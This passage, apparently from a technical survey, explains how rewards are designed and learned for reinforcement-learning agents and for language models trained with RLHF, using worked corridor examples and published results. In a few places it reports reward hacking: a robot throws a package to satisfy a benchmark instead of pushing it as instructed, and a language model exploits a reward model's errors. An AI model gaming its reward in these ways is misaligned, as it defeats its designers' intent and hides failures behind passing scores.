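$$\nabla_\phi Q^d(s,a) = \nabla_\phi R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla_\phi Q^{d-1}(s',b^*),$$

where $b^*$ is the action the planner would choose in $s'$. If the parameter is a bonus, the sensitivity is the discounted number of times the agent expects to collect the bonus under its plan. The planner can compute it alongside the scores.

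Suppose the parameter is a bonus $\beta$ for going right from state 3, and the planner looks two steps ahead. Raising $\beta$ by 0.05 raises the score of "right" by 0.05 in state 3 and by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 in state 2. With a constant of 10 in the exponential, the chance of going right rises from 50% to 62% in state 3 and to 61% in state 2. The average time to get out falls from 14 steps to 10.3, so raising the bonus increases the objective return. But in state 4, the planner compares leaving, worth 0.9, with going back for the bonus, worth $0.9\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the planner begins to turn back, so the objective return falls and the gradient changes sign.

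PGRD estimates all this from experience. After each step, it adds $\alpha\,r\,z$ to the parameters, where $r$ is the objective reward just received and $z$ is a decaying sum of recent sensitivities. Sorg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model and under some technical conditions, the parameters settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum.

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD on the foraging grid with the worm, where moves now failed one time in ten. The reward started as the objective reward. Within 5,000 steps, adjusting it beat leaving it alone at every planning depth too short to reach the worm from every square. When the reward had one adjustable number for each pair of observation and action, the agents approached the best possible score at all depths. A compact reward built from recency bonuses got there faster at medium depths but fell short at the shortest ones. Sorg and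 colleagues also tuned the step size and decay rate separately for each depth, so PGRD saves less over exhaustive search than it would if the 5,000 steps were all it needed.

PGRD took more than ten times as long to learn when Sorg and colleagues gave its planner a fixed, incorrect model that left out the walls between the corridors. Deeper planning slowed learning further, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. All the agents eventually reached the best score, as expected from another theorem in the paper. For any scores $C(s,a)$ that would make the planner act well, the designer can set the reward to $C(s,a)$ minus the future value that the faulty model will add, so that the planner computes exactly $C$. But the agent has to learn that correction for every observation and action.

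In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) put PGRD inside each member of a two-agent team. Each agent plans with its own reward and adjusts that reward according to the team's common payoff. The agents can't communicate, so each predicts the other's actions from how often the other has chosen them. Because both rewards keep changing, neither agent faces a fixed learning problem, and Liu and colleagues warn that this could prevent convergence or create poor local optima. Learning remained stable in their two small test worlds. The teams did better than teams that planned with the common payoff, even after counting the computing time spent on learning rewards, and separate rewards helped the agents take on different roles.

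### Learned rewards for larger learners

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied the chain rule to learners that have no planner. Its method, LIRPG, trains the learner on the objective reward plus a learned reward $R_\phi(s,a)$. After each policy update, it moves $\phi$ in the direction that would have made the updated policy earn more objective reward. LIRPG improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested with A2C, a policy-gradient method. With PPO, it helped in four of five simulated robot tasks with a reward delay of 20.

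The agents with and without the learned reward had the same network and settings, so the comparison did not give them equal computing time. Zheng and his co-authors also call for more work on when a learned reward helps. Devidze points out that the method fails on tasks where the learner never earns any objective reward. SORS, another method that learns rewards online, fails there too, because it trains a reward to rank the learner's episodes in the same order as the objective does, and episodes that all score 0 have no order.

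### Adding a reason to explore

EXPLORS, the method for the third case in Devidze's thesis, keeps the learned reward and adds a bonus for unfamiliar states:

$$R(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + R_\phi(s,a) + B(s), \qquad B(s) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the objective reward, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$ and states like it, plus a constant that caps the bonus for a new state. The bonus leads the learner to states where it might find objective reward, and the learned reward then helps it use what it finds. When an action leads to a higher objective return than the learner's average from that state, the method raises the learned reward for that action relative to other actions there. Devidze derives this rule for a simple tabular policy-gradient learner, but the rule needs only sample episodes, so a teacher can combine it with any learning algorithm.

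Suppose the coin-tossing learner walks straight out of the corridor in its first successful episode, with all its value estimates at 0. With a rate of 1, the rule adds a quarter of each return to the learned reward for "right" and subtracts the same amount for "left". This amount is 0.16 in state 1 and rises to 0.25 in state 5. After one episode, the learned reward therefore favors "right" in all five states, whereas a Q-learner on the objective reward needs five episodes to pass the value back to state 1. A policy-gradient learner already gets this information from the returns, so it probably gains less from the rule.

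Devidze proves a theorem about a chain of states in which the learner starts partway along and can leave at either end, but only the right-hand exit gives a reward. There are $n_1$ states to the right of the start and $n_2$ to the left. The last column uses $n_1=20$ and $n_2=10$.

| The learner trains on the objective reward and | Steps to learn the best policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
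| the learned reward | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
| the bonus | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 640 |
| both | at most $n_1+n_2+2$ | 32 |

The 32 steps are enough for one walk to the left-hand exit and one to the right-hand exit.

The exponential figures come more from the simplified learner in the proof than from the chain. A learner that tossed a coin at every step would reach the rewarded exit about once every 672 steps. A Q-learner with a step size of 1 would learn the best policy after at most 21 such exits, or about 14,000 steps. That is far more than 32 but far less than half a million.

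Devidze tested EXPLORS on a similar chain, the grid of four rooms and the line with a key, each with and without distractor states. Distractors can cause problems for methods that rely on bonuses alone, because the bonuses can keep drawing the learner to new or unpredictable places after it has found the goal. The learners used REINFORCE in all three environments, and also Q-learning on the chain. Devidze reports that EXPLORS sped up learning under both sparse and noisy rewards. All three environments are small, and *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) lists two open problems: testing in more complex environments and balancing learned rewards with bonuses.

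The balance matters because invariance does not hold while the bonus lasts. With $\lambda=1$ and a cap of 1, the bonus for a corridor state falls to 0.1 after 99 visits. Until then, at the current bonus, moving around inside the corridor forever is worth more than 1, the value of leaving from state 5. A learner that treated the current bonus as permanent would stay inside for about 500 steps, unless the learned reward led it to leave.

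### Learning how far to trust a hint

Designers often do have some idea of what helps, but they don't know how good the idea is. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, give the learner a reward of the form

$$R_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,\bar R(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,\text{hint}(s,a)$$

and adjust all three functions so that the learner does well on the objective. If the hint misleads the learner, $\phi_3$ can shrink to 0 or turn negative. In one grid, the designer's hint paid 50 for entering the centre and the goal paid 100, which invites the learner to go in and out of the centre for ever. The method, called BARFI, learned to penalise entering the centre.

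LIRPG looks one policy update ahead. BARFI lets the learner train until its policy settles, and asks how the settled policy would shift if the reward changed slightly. Storing the whole training run to work this out would take too much memory. At the settled policy, however, the learner's expected update $\Delta$ is 0, and it must still be 0 after the shift, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}.$$

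For example, suppose a learner makes a single choice between "left" and "right", with a bonus $\phi$ for "right". It has a preference $\theta$ for "right" and chooses it with probability $p$, and a regularisation term pulls $\theta$ back towards 0. If $\Delta = p(1-p)\phi - 0.1\,\theta$, a learner without a bonus settles at $\theta=0$ and $p=1/2$, where the formula gives $d\theta/d\phi = 0.25/0.1 = 2.5$. One update with a step size of 0.1 would move $\theta$ by only 0.025 per unit of bonus, a hundredth of the eventual effect. With millions of parameters, inverting $\partial\Delta/\partial\theta$ exactly takes too much computation, so BARFI approximates the inverse with a series that takes computation proportional to the number of parameters.

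BARFI also adjusts the learner's discount factor, with a small penalty for keeping it high. A learner can do well with a low discount factor only if the reward quickly indicates which actions are good. Sowerby and colleagues' subjective discount is based on the same idea.

The main test used four combinations of task and hint. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a cart, and the best possible score is 500. In MountainCar, it must rock a weak car out of a valley, and the best possible score is about 1.

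| Training reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, hint for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Objective plus hint | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Objective plus hint as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that never failed, but a simpler method scored higher on every CartPole task. A designer who knows a hint is good therefore does better by adding it directly.

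In three of the four columns of the bottom row, the hint depends on the action, which the theorem on potential-based shaping does not allow, so those results do not test the theorem. The shaping terms then cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, the negative of the first action's score, which depends on the action the learner chooses. Suppose "right" has a score of 1 in every corridor state and "left" a score of 0. Going right from state 4 and walking out is then worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while going left once first is worth 0.729. The learner therefore avoids the actions the hint recommends, which explains why the good hint failed and the bad hint worked in CartPole.

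The hint for speed also failed as a potential, and another result of Gupta and colleagues may explain why. They prove that a potential defined on states doesn't change the average update of a policy-gradient learner. The potential subtracts the same amount from the return of every action in a state, so it affects only how much the updates vary from sample to sample. A potential that is too high makes them vary more, as one above 1.62 would in state 3 of the corridor, where the two returns were 0.81 and 0.656.

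Gupta and colleagues also tried BARFI on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a neural-network policy. The objective was to move forward, and the hint was a penalty on the force at the joints. All methods learned with the usual penalty, but only BARFI and a variant that needs more computation made progress when the penalty was four times as large. BARFI may learn to ignore the penalty because it treats it as a hint, so a designer who cares about energy use should include it in the objective.

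### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

*Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) addresses tasks that have no step-by-step objective, only an overall score, such as the Sharpe ratio in finance, which combines average gain with risk. The method alternates between fitting a reward whose totals predict the score of recent batches of episodes and training a PPO learner on that reward. It beat the winner of a 2020 autonomous driving competition in the competition's simulator. The designer has to know the formula that turns the averages into the final score.

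They describe this as a generalisation of the optimal reward problem, which maximises the average score that Singh and colleagues' fitness function gives to histories. That function can score a whole history in any way, but averaging these scores can't reproduce a policy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average gain over many histories divided by the standard deviation of those gains.

### Searching with whole training runs

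A method that trains a separate learner for each candidate reward doesn't need a gradient. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues mentioned that others were searching for rewards with genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidates and vary them to produce the next generation. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), early evolutionary methods tuned the numbers in reward templates that people had written, so people still had to decide what the reward could depend on.

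Language models can write rewards. In simulated robotics, a reward is normally a short program that reads positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator and returns a number. Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka in 2023, in which a language model writes several such programs from a description of the task. Eureka trains an agent on each program and selects the best. The language model then receives statistics on each component of the reward and writes improved versions. Lee and colleagues say that Eureka and a 2024 follow-up matched or surpassed expert-written rewards on standard movement and manipulation tasks. In the follow-up, prompts about safety made the rewards harder to hack.

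Statistics don't reveal how the robot achieved its score. In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Under Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target, which counts as success in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues therefore define the problem in terms of an instruction $I$:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ S\big(L(E,R),\,I\big).$$

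Here $L(E,R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm $L$ produces when it trains on reward $R$ in environment $E$, and $S$ scores how well that policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The definition extends Singh and colleagues' problem, where $L$ corresponds to their agent $A$ and $S$ replaces their fitness function $F$. But $F$ scores a whole lifetime, including the mistakes the agent makes while learning, whereas $S$ scores only the finished policy. A reward that leads to many accidents in training can therefore still score well if the final behaviour is good.

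### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5, a model that accepts images as well as text, for every step except the training. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs, each a weighted sum with one component per subtask. After an agent has trained on each program, GPT-5 looks at videos of the results, rates every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains its ratings. RDA keeps the program with the highest average rating. GPT-5 then revises the subtasks and writes the next set of programs, and the process runs for five rounds.

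In the package task, a robot trained with one early reward leaned on the box with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask "place both hands on the box" 0.5 and noted that the contact was weak. The next reward program multiplied the reward for moving the box by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so the robot earned nothing for moving the box unless both hands touched it.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, such as inserting a plug, and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. Alignment is GPT-4.1's average rating of how well the trained robots followed the instruction in videos, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Success means that the robot reached the goal according to the benchmark's own test.

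| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 1 for success, otherwise 0 | 0.28 | 0.17 | – | – |

RDA was also the only method that solved the plug task. On the humanoid tasks, it beat Eureka only in alignment. RDA chooses rewards using one OpenAI model's ratings, and another OpenAI model measures alignment, so some of the difference could come from biases the two models share. Lee and colleagues don't compare the ratings with people's judgements. The package example suggests that much of the difference is real, since a thrown box plainly violates the instruction.

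To see which parts of RDA mattered, Lee and colleagues added its features to Eureka one at a time, on the plug and package tasks. Starting each round from the best trained robot of the previous one raised success from 0.50 to 0.55. Adding video analysis raised success to 0.83 and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the tasks into subtasks brought success to 1.0. Using eight candidate reward programs per round instead of one raised success from 0.20 to 1.0.

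RDA failed on the basketball task, where the robot has to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. The reward for catching kept the robot from exploring throws. RDA doesn't guarantee invariance, so a reward for an early stage can interfere with learning the rest of the task, much like the bonus in the corridor that keeps the deeper planners inside.

Other recent systems also use images to check rewards. Lee and colleagues mention a 2025 system for the racing game Gran Turismo that uses a vision-language model to filter out unsafe candidates, and Prompt-to-Policy (2026), which divides the work among specialised agents and has a vision-language model judge the episodes. They think RDA differs from earlier systems mainly in using explanations to guide specific edits.

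### Cost, signal and assumptions

| Method | Training needed | If the learner never earns objective reward | Requirements for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGRD | One run | The reward stays the same | Plans ahead by a known procedure |
| LIRPG | One run | The learned reward stays the same | Uses a policy gradient |
| EXPLORS | One run | The bonus still leads it to new states | Can supply sample episodes |
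| BARFI | One long run, in which the policy settles repeatedly | The hint may still lead it there | Settles, under an update rule that BARFI can differentiate |
| Eureka and RDA | 20 or 40 runs in Lee and colleagues' tests | The language model can still write and revise rewards | Can start again for each candidate |

A search needs few candidate rewards when a language model proposes them. RDA tried 20 on a tabletop task, while Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 in one simulation. But each RDA candidate trained for 50 million steps instead of 75,000, so the search took about a billion steps, plus the language-model calls. The humanoid searches used 40 candidates with 10 million steps each. Searches this long are feasible because simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once. They would not be feasible with a physical robot, or with a human learner, who can't forget the last attempt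 and start again.

Unlike the gradient methods, the language model has also learned from text and images how people push boxes and plug in chargers. The designer therefore doesn't have to know the solution, but the model already contains some information about it. For a task unlike anything in its training data, the search might need many more candidates.

The comparison with rewards written by people gives the search an advantage. Those rewards were used as the benchmarks supply them, while RDA and Eureka had 20 or 40 training runs to fit their rewards to the learner. Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same computing budget as RDA, but their baselines don't include an agent that trains on one reward for the whole billion steps, which Bratman and colleagues' test for strong mitigation would require.

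## What happens when the learner changes

The bonus of 0.3 for moving right from state 2 of the corridor traps a learner with $\gamma = 0.9$, but it does no harm to a less far-sighted learner with $\gamma = 0.6$. In state 3, the learner with $\gamma = 0.6$ values walking out at 0.36 and going back for the bonus forever at 0.28, so it walks out. For the learner with $\gamma = 0.9$, these values are 0.81 and 1.42, so it never leaves.

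For a bonus of size $b$, looping from state 3 is worth $\gamma b/(1-\gamma^2)$ and walking out is worth $\gamma^2$. The bonus therefore traps the learner when

$$b > \gamma\,(1-\gamma^2).$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Walking out from state 3 | Looping for a bonus of 0.3 | Largest safe bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.273 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.384 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.288 |
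| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 0.171 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 14.9 | 0.020 |

The limit is highest near $\gamma = 0.58$ and falls on both sides. A very short-sighted learner also loops, because the exit is one step further away than the bonus and its value is discounted more. A bonus of 0.3 is safe only for discount factors between about 0.34 and 0.79, so a designer who tested it only at 0.6 would miss the looping outside that range.

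### Reward overfitting

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, apply the idea to rewards. A learning context is a learning algorithm together with its settings and its environment. Let $M_D(r)$ be the average score, by the true measure of the task, of the policies that the contexts in a set $D$ learn from reward $r$. Reward $r_1$ is overfit to a smaller set $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

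$$M_{D_1}(r_1) > M_{D_1}(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad M_{D}(r_1) < M_{D}(r_2).$$

Suppose $D_1$ contains only the depth-1 planner, which leaves the corridor in 12 steps on average with the 0.3 bonus and in 21 without it. If $D$ contains both this planner and one that solves the task exactly at $\gamma = 0.9$, the objective reward is better overall, because the exact planner never leaves the corridor when there is a bonus.

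Booth and colleagues measured how common this is in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained 10 Q-learners on each of 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by score, and repeated this with other discount factors and step sizes. To compare algorithms, they trained Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, on 107 rewards written by experts.

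The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Step size 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
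| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that a reward that beats another for the first learner has a 56% chance of beating it for the second. The two policy-gradient methods had the most similar rankings, and for both, the best of the 107 rewards was the objective reward.

Some of this disagreement is noise, since a ranking based on 10 runs per reward would change somewhat if the runs were repeated. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but about half as large. A reward that Booth and colleagues tested 1,000 more times scored about 94,000 at $\gamma = 0.8$ and 13,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Its only positive value was for being neither hungry nor thirsty, so the far-sighted learner probably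 learned too slowly to master the task in 2,000 episodes, rather than getting caught in a loop.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task in an hour. All the available algorithms could learn from the objective reward, yet 97% of the participants added hints to it. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and settled on one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that, with DDQN, PPO or A2C at standard settings, did clearly better than their final choice. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

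This test of overfitting is loose, because it counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward won with any one of the three algorithms by a margin equal to 2% of the highest conceivable score. Participants also earned a $10 bonus if their final agent scored among the top ten, so they had no reason to care whether their reward suited another learner. But people usually design rewards by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had found their latest reward that way.

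Automated searches can also overfit. Metoyer's evolved rewards lost part of their advantage with fresh random seeds. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that a search using rewards written by a language model found much better policies for a simulated quadcopter and a robot arm than the original rewards did. However, the new rewards could generalise poorly. Booth and colleagues add that automated methods usually settle the reward first and then tune the learner, which may be worse than tuning both together.

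Overfitting also distorts comparisons between algorithms. If a designer tunes the reward to a learner and then removes one of the learner's components, performance may drop only because the reward no longer fits. Sorg's rewards for the Dark Room and Windy worlds kept almost all their gain when he swapped them between the worlds, but he used the same planner in both, so the swap did not test a change of learner.

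### A heartbeat detector with two algorithms

In the corridor, the objective reward was the safe choice, while the success of the designed reward depended on the learner. The reverse can also happen. Tian, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Intelligence on the Edge*, trained agents to find heartbeats in noisy 1.25-second recordings. The agent applies three filters to the signal in sequence and receives a reward only after the last.

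They judge the result by its F-1 score, which counts correct detections (TP), false detections (FP) and missed heartbeats (FN):

$$\text{F-1} = \frac{TP}{TP + 0.5\,(FP+FN)}.$$

The agents normally trained on a designed reward, $10\,TP - 5\,FP - 5\,FN$, where TP, FP and FN are true positives, false positives and false negatives. When trained on F-1 itself, PPO learned more slowly and less steadily but ended at a comparable score. SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns action values and reuses past experience, reached about 0.6, more than 0.35 below its score with the designed reward.

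Tian and colleagues think the designed reward is easier to learn from because it penalizes each kind of error separately. Suppose a recording contains one heartbeat. An agent that misses it gets an F-1 score of 0 whether it reports three false heartbeats or none. The designed reward is −20 in the first case and −5 in the second, so an agent that has found no heartbeats yet can still learn to make fewer false detections.

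This would slow down any learner, so it doesn't explain why SAC was affected so much more than PPO. The scale of the reward may be part of the reason. SAC also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, which Tian and colleagues gave a weight of 0.2. Each filter consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1. Choosing them uniformly at random earns a bonus of 0.2 × 8 × ln 2 ≈ 1.1 per filter, and choosing them precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.1, earns about −1.4. Precision therefore lowers the bonus by 2.5 per filter, while a perfect F-1 score earns only 1 for the whole episode. With the designed reward, every heartbeat found earns 10. If this is the cause, multiplying F-1 by ten would help SAC, although it changes neither the task nor its best policy.

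### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, a neural network that rates text. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on which language model will train on the scores, so it can't measure how well the reward model suits a particular language model.

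Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a small language model by current standards, to answer factual questions. They trained the reward models for different lengths of time, and the reward models' accuracy on factuality ranged from 64% to 77%. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models on factuality, relevance and completeness.

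The evidence for this paradox is thin. It comes from a single dataset, and reward models judged the final answers. These judges were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the most accurate reward models in the experiment, so their errors could have changed which language model ranked first. Chen and colleagues also found no common pattern in the rewards that worked best. Compared with the rewards from the most accurate model, they were higher and more varied for relevance, higher but less varied for factuality, and lower but more varied for completeness.

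Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a reason why accuracy may not be enough. A policy-gradient learner improves by comparing the rewards of the answers it currently produces. If these rewards are nearly equal, it learns almost nothing, even if their order is perfect. They measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the reward over the learner's own answers, and prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least in proportion to

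$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a reward model ranks them correctly with scores of 0, 0.01 and 1. A learner that gives the three answers equally often has a reward variance of 0.22. If it gives the best answer only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the variance is 0.0098, about 22 times lower, because most of its answers score 0 or 0.01. Sowerby and colleagues' action gap also measures how clearly a reward separates good from bad choices, but it is the same for every learner. Razin and colleagues prove that, given two different learners and two reward models, each model can be the better teacher for one learner and arbitrarily slow for the other.

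Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, scaled to the same range. One was perfectly accurate by construction but had its scores squeezed together, and it led to much slower progress on the ground truth than less accurate models did. Across six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and progress in the first pass through the data was 0.83, and averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with progress, partly because the set included the squeezed model. They also trained several language models on four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the language model.

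A reward model's accuracy predicts performance when nothing learns from the reward. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per question, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers.

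Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train one language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3. PPO raised the average to about the same level with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different relative of the language model, even if that reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. Reward models trained on a different kind of question also gave worse results.

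Later work has mostly looked for better benchmarks. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also compares 17 reward models used to train the same language model. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the paper's new benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) covers reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy has a correlation of 0.37 with the trained model's quality, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checks the reasoning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch the "proxy gap" and reports that its scores predict best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

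The people who ran each of these comparisons also made the benchmark that won. The accuracies in *R-Align* range only from 73% to 76%, which is too narrow to expect a strong correlation. A benchmark that predicts results for one language model may also not predict them for another. Most of the evidence supports the modest conclusion that a very inaccurate reward model trains a learner badly, while among reasonably accurate ones, fit with the learner matters more than accuracy. Chen and colleagues' stronger claim, that moderate accuracy is best, has much less support.

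### Designing for a learner the teacher doesn't know

One remedy is to choose a reward that leaves room for error. A corridor bonus below 0.09 is safe for every discount factor from 0.5 to 0.95, because the limit is 0.375 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.093 at $\gamma = 0.95$. But no positive bonus is safe for all learners, since the limit approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Potential-based shaping has no such limit if the teacher computes the reward with each learner's own discount factor, but it may not help every learner learn faster.

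*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for a teacher that is unsure how the learner will respond. The teacher (leader) can add rewards to certain states, up to a total budget, and the learner (follower) then does what is best for itself. In the main example, a defender places decoys in a computer network to draw an attacker away from real targets.

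The learner may break ties the wrong way, value the rewards differently than the teacher assumed, or fail to choose its best option. Suppose a learner in state 3 of the corridor can walk out, which is worth 0.81 to it, or give up and do something else worth 0.9. Raising the exit reward from 1 to 1.11 makes the two options about equal, so the learner might do either. Raising it to 1.2 makes walking out worth 0.97, so the learner walks out even if the teacher has underestimated the alternative by 0.07.

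Wu and colleagues call a solution with this kind of slack an optimal interior-point allocation. They prove that it protects the leader against ties, against limited errors about the follower's reward, and against three models of followers that choose somewhat worse options. It exists whenever the leader could get its best result without using the whole budget, assuming ties went its way. They also prove that no solution is safe against ties unless an interior-point allocation exists. In the example, a budget of only 0.11 lets the teacher produce a tie but no slack.

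These guarantees apply to a follower that already acts at or near its best, with a discount factor that the leader knows. They don't cover a learner that is still training, so the teacher could not have used them to foresee the problem with SAC. They also don't cover the move from $\gamma = 0.6$ to $\gamma = 0.9$.

### Removing the designed reward

A teacher can also use the designed reward early in training and then switch to the objective reward. Razin and colleagues' results give this some support, although each language model in their experiments kept one reward throughout. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a less accurate reward model sometimes improved the ground truth score faster than training on the ground truth itself. With longer training, the gains from the reward models levelled off sooner than those from the ground truth, and the score could even fall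 as the language model exploited the reward models' errors. A developer who trains on human preferences has no ground truth reward to switch to, and can only stop early.

Removing a bonus guarantees that the last updates optimize the objective, but whether the learner recovers from a bad bonus depends on how it learns. Suppose the 0.3 bonus has trapped a Q-learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ in a loop, and the teacher then removes the bonus. The learner's value estimates are now too high, and they fall as it repeats the loop without the bonus, until leaving looks better. A policy-gradient learner trapped in the same way may never recover. It almost always turns back in state 3, so nearly every episode reaches its time limit without any reward and leaves the policy unchanged.

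### Testing across learners

The direct way to check a reward across learners is to train several on it and compare them on the objective. This gives a statistical guarantee at most, and only for learners like the ones tested. If a reward works for 10 learners drawn at random from a population, it could still fail for up to 26% of that population, at 95% confidence. In practice, designers don't draw learners at random. Booth and colleagues suspect that someone who has tried a reward with one algorithm usually changes that algorithm's settings next, rather than switching algorithms.

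Such tests also take a lot of computing time. For each of the 107 handwritten rewards, Booth and colleagues trained 10 agents with each of three deep learning algorithms. At 3 to 11 minutes per agent, that comes to between 160 and 590 hours for one small grid.

It may take less work to design a new reward for each learner, as EXPADARD does in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then retune the algorithm's reward for each learner and still compare all the learners on the task's reward. Similarly, Malik and colleagues suggest that developers reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to build one that fits their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model as it is.

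## Whether a training reward can be read as a statement of intent

If designers define one reward for the task and another for the learner, as Booth and colleagues advise, anyone who finds a reward in someone else's code has to work out which of the two it is. Mistaking the learner's reward for the task's can be badly misleading. The foraging agent that could not see its worm had designers who wanted it only to eat worms, but the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the agent had not taken recently.

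Even if the agent ate as often as the unbounded agent, at 0.1153 worms per step, eating would add only 0.147 × 0.1153 ≈ 0.017 to the reward per step, while recency can add up to 0.989. An agent that bumps into the same wall twice in a row gets no recency bonus for the second bump, and the missed bonus equals the reward for eating 0.989 / 0.147 ≈ 6.7 worms. If the weights expressed the designers' preferences, the designers would rather lose six worms than have the agent repeat itself once.

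Researchers disagree about what a reader can infer from a reward. Some think it expresses the goal, some require it to rank outcomes as people would, some treat it as evidence about a goal that nobody has written down, and some hold that it only shapes the learner.

### Reward as the goal

The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. Abel, Dabney and colleagues test a precise version of it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). The designer specifies a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. A reward expresses the task if the values it assigns from the starting state fit that set or ranking. The paper proves that all three kinds include tasks that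 no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward is one that can't depend on what happened earlier.

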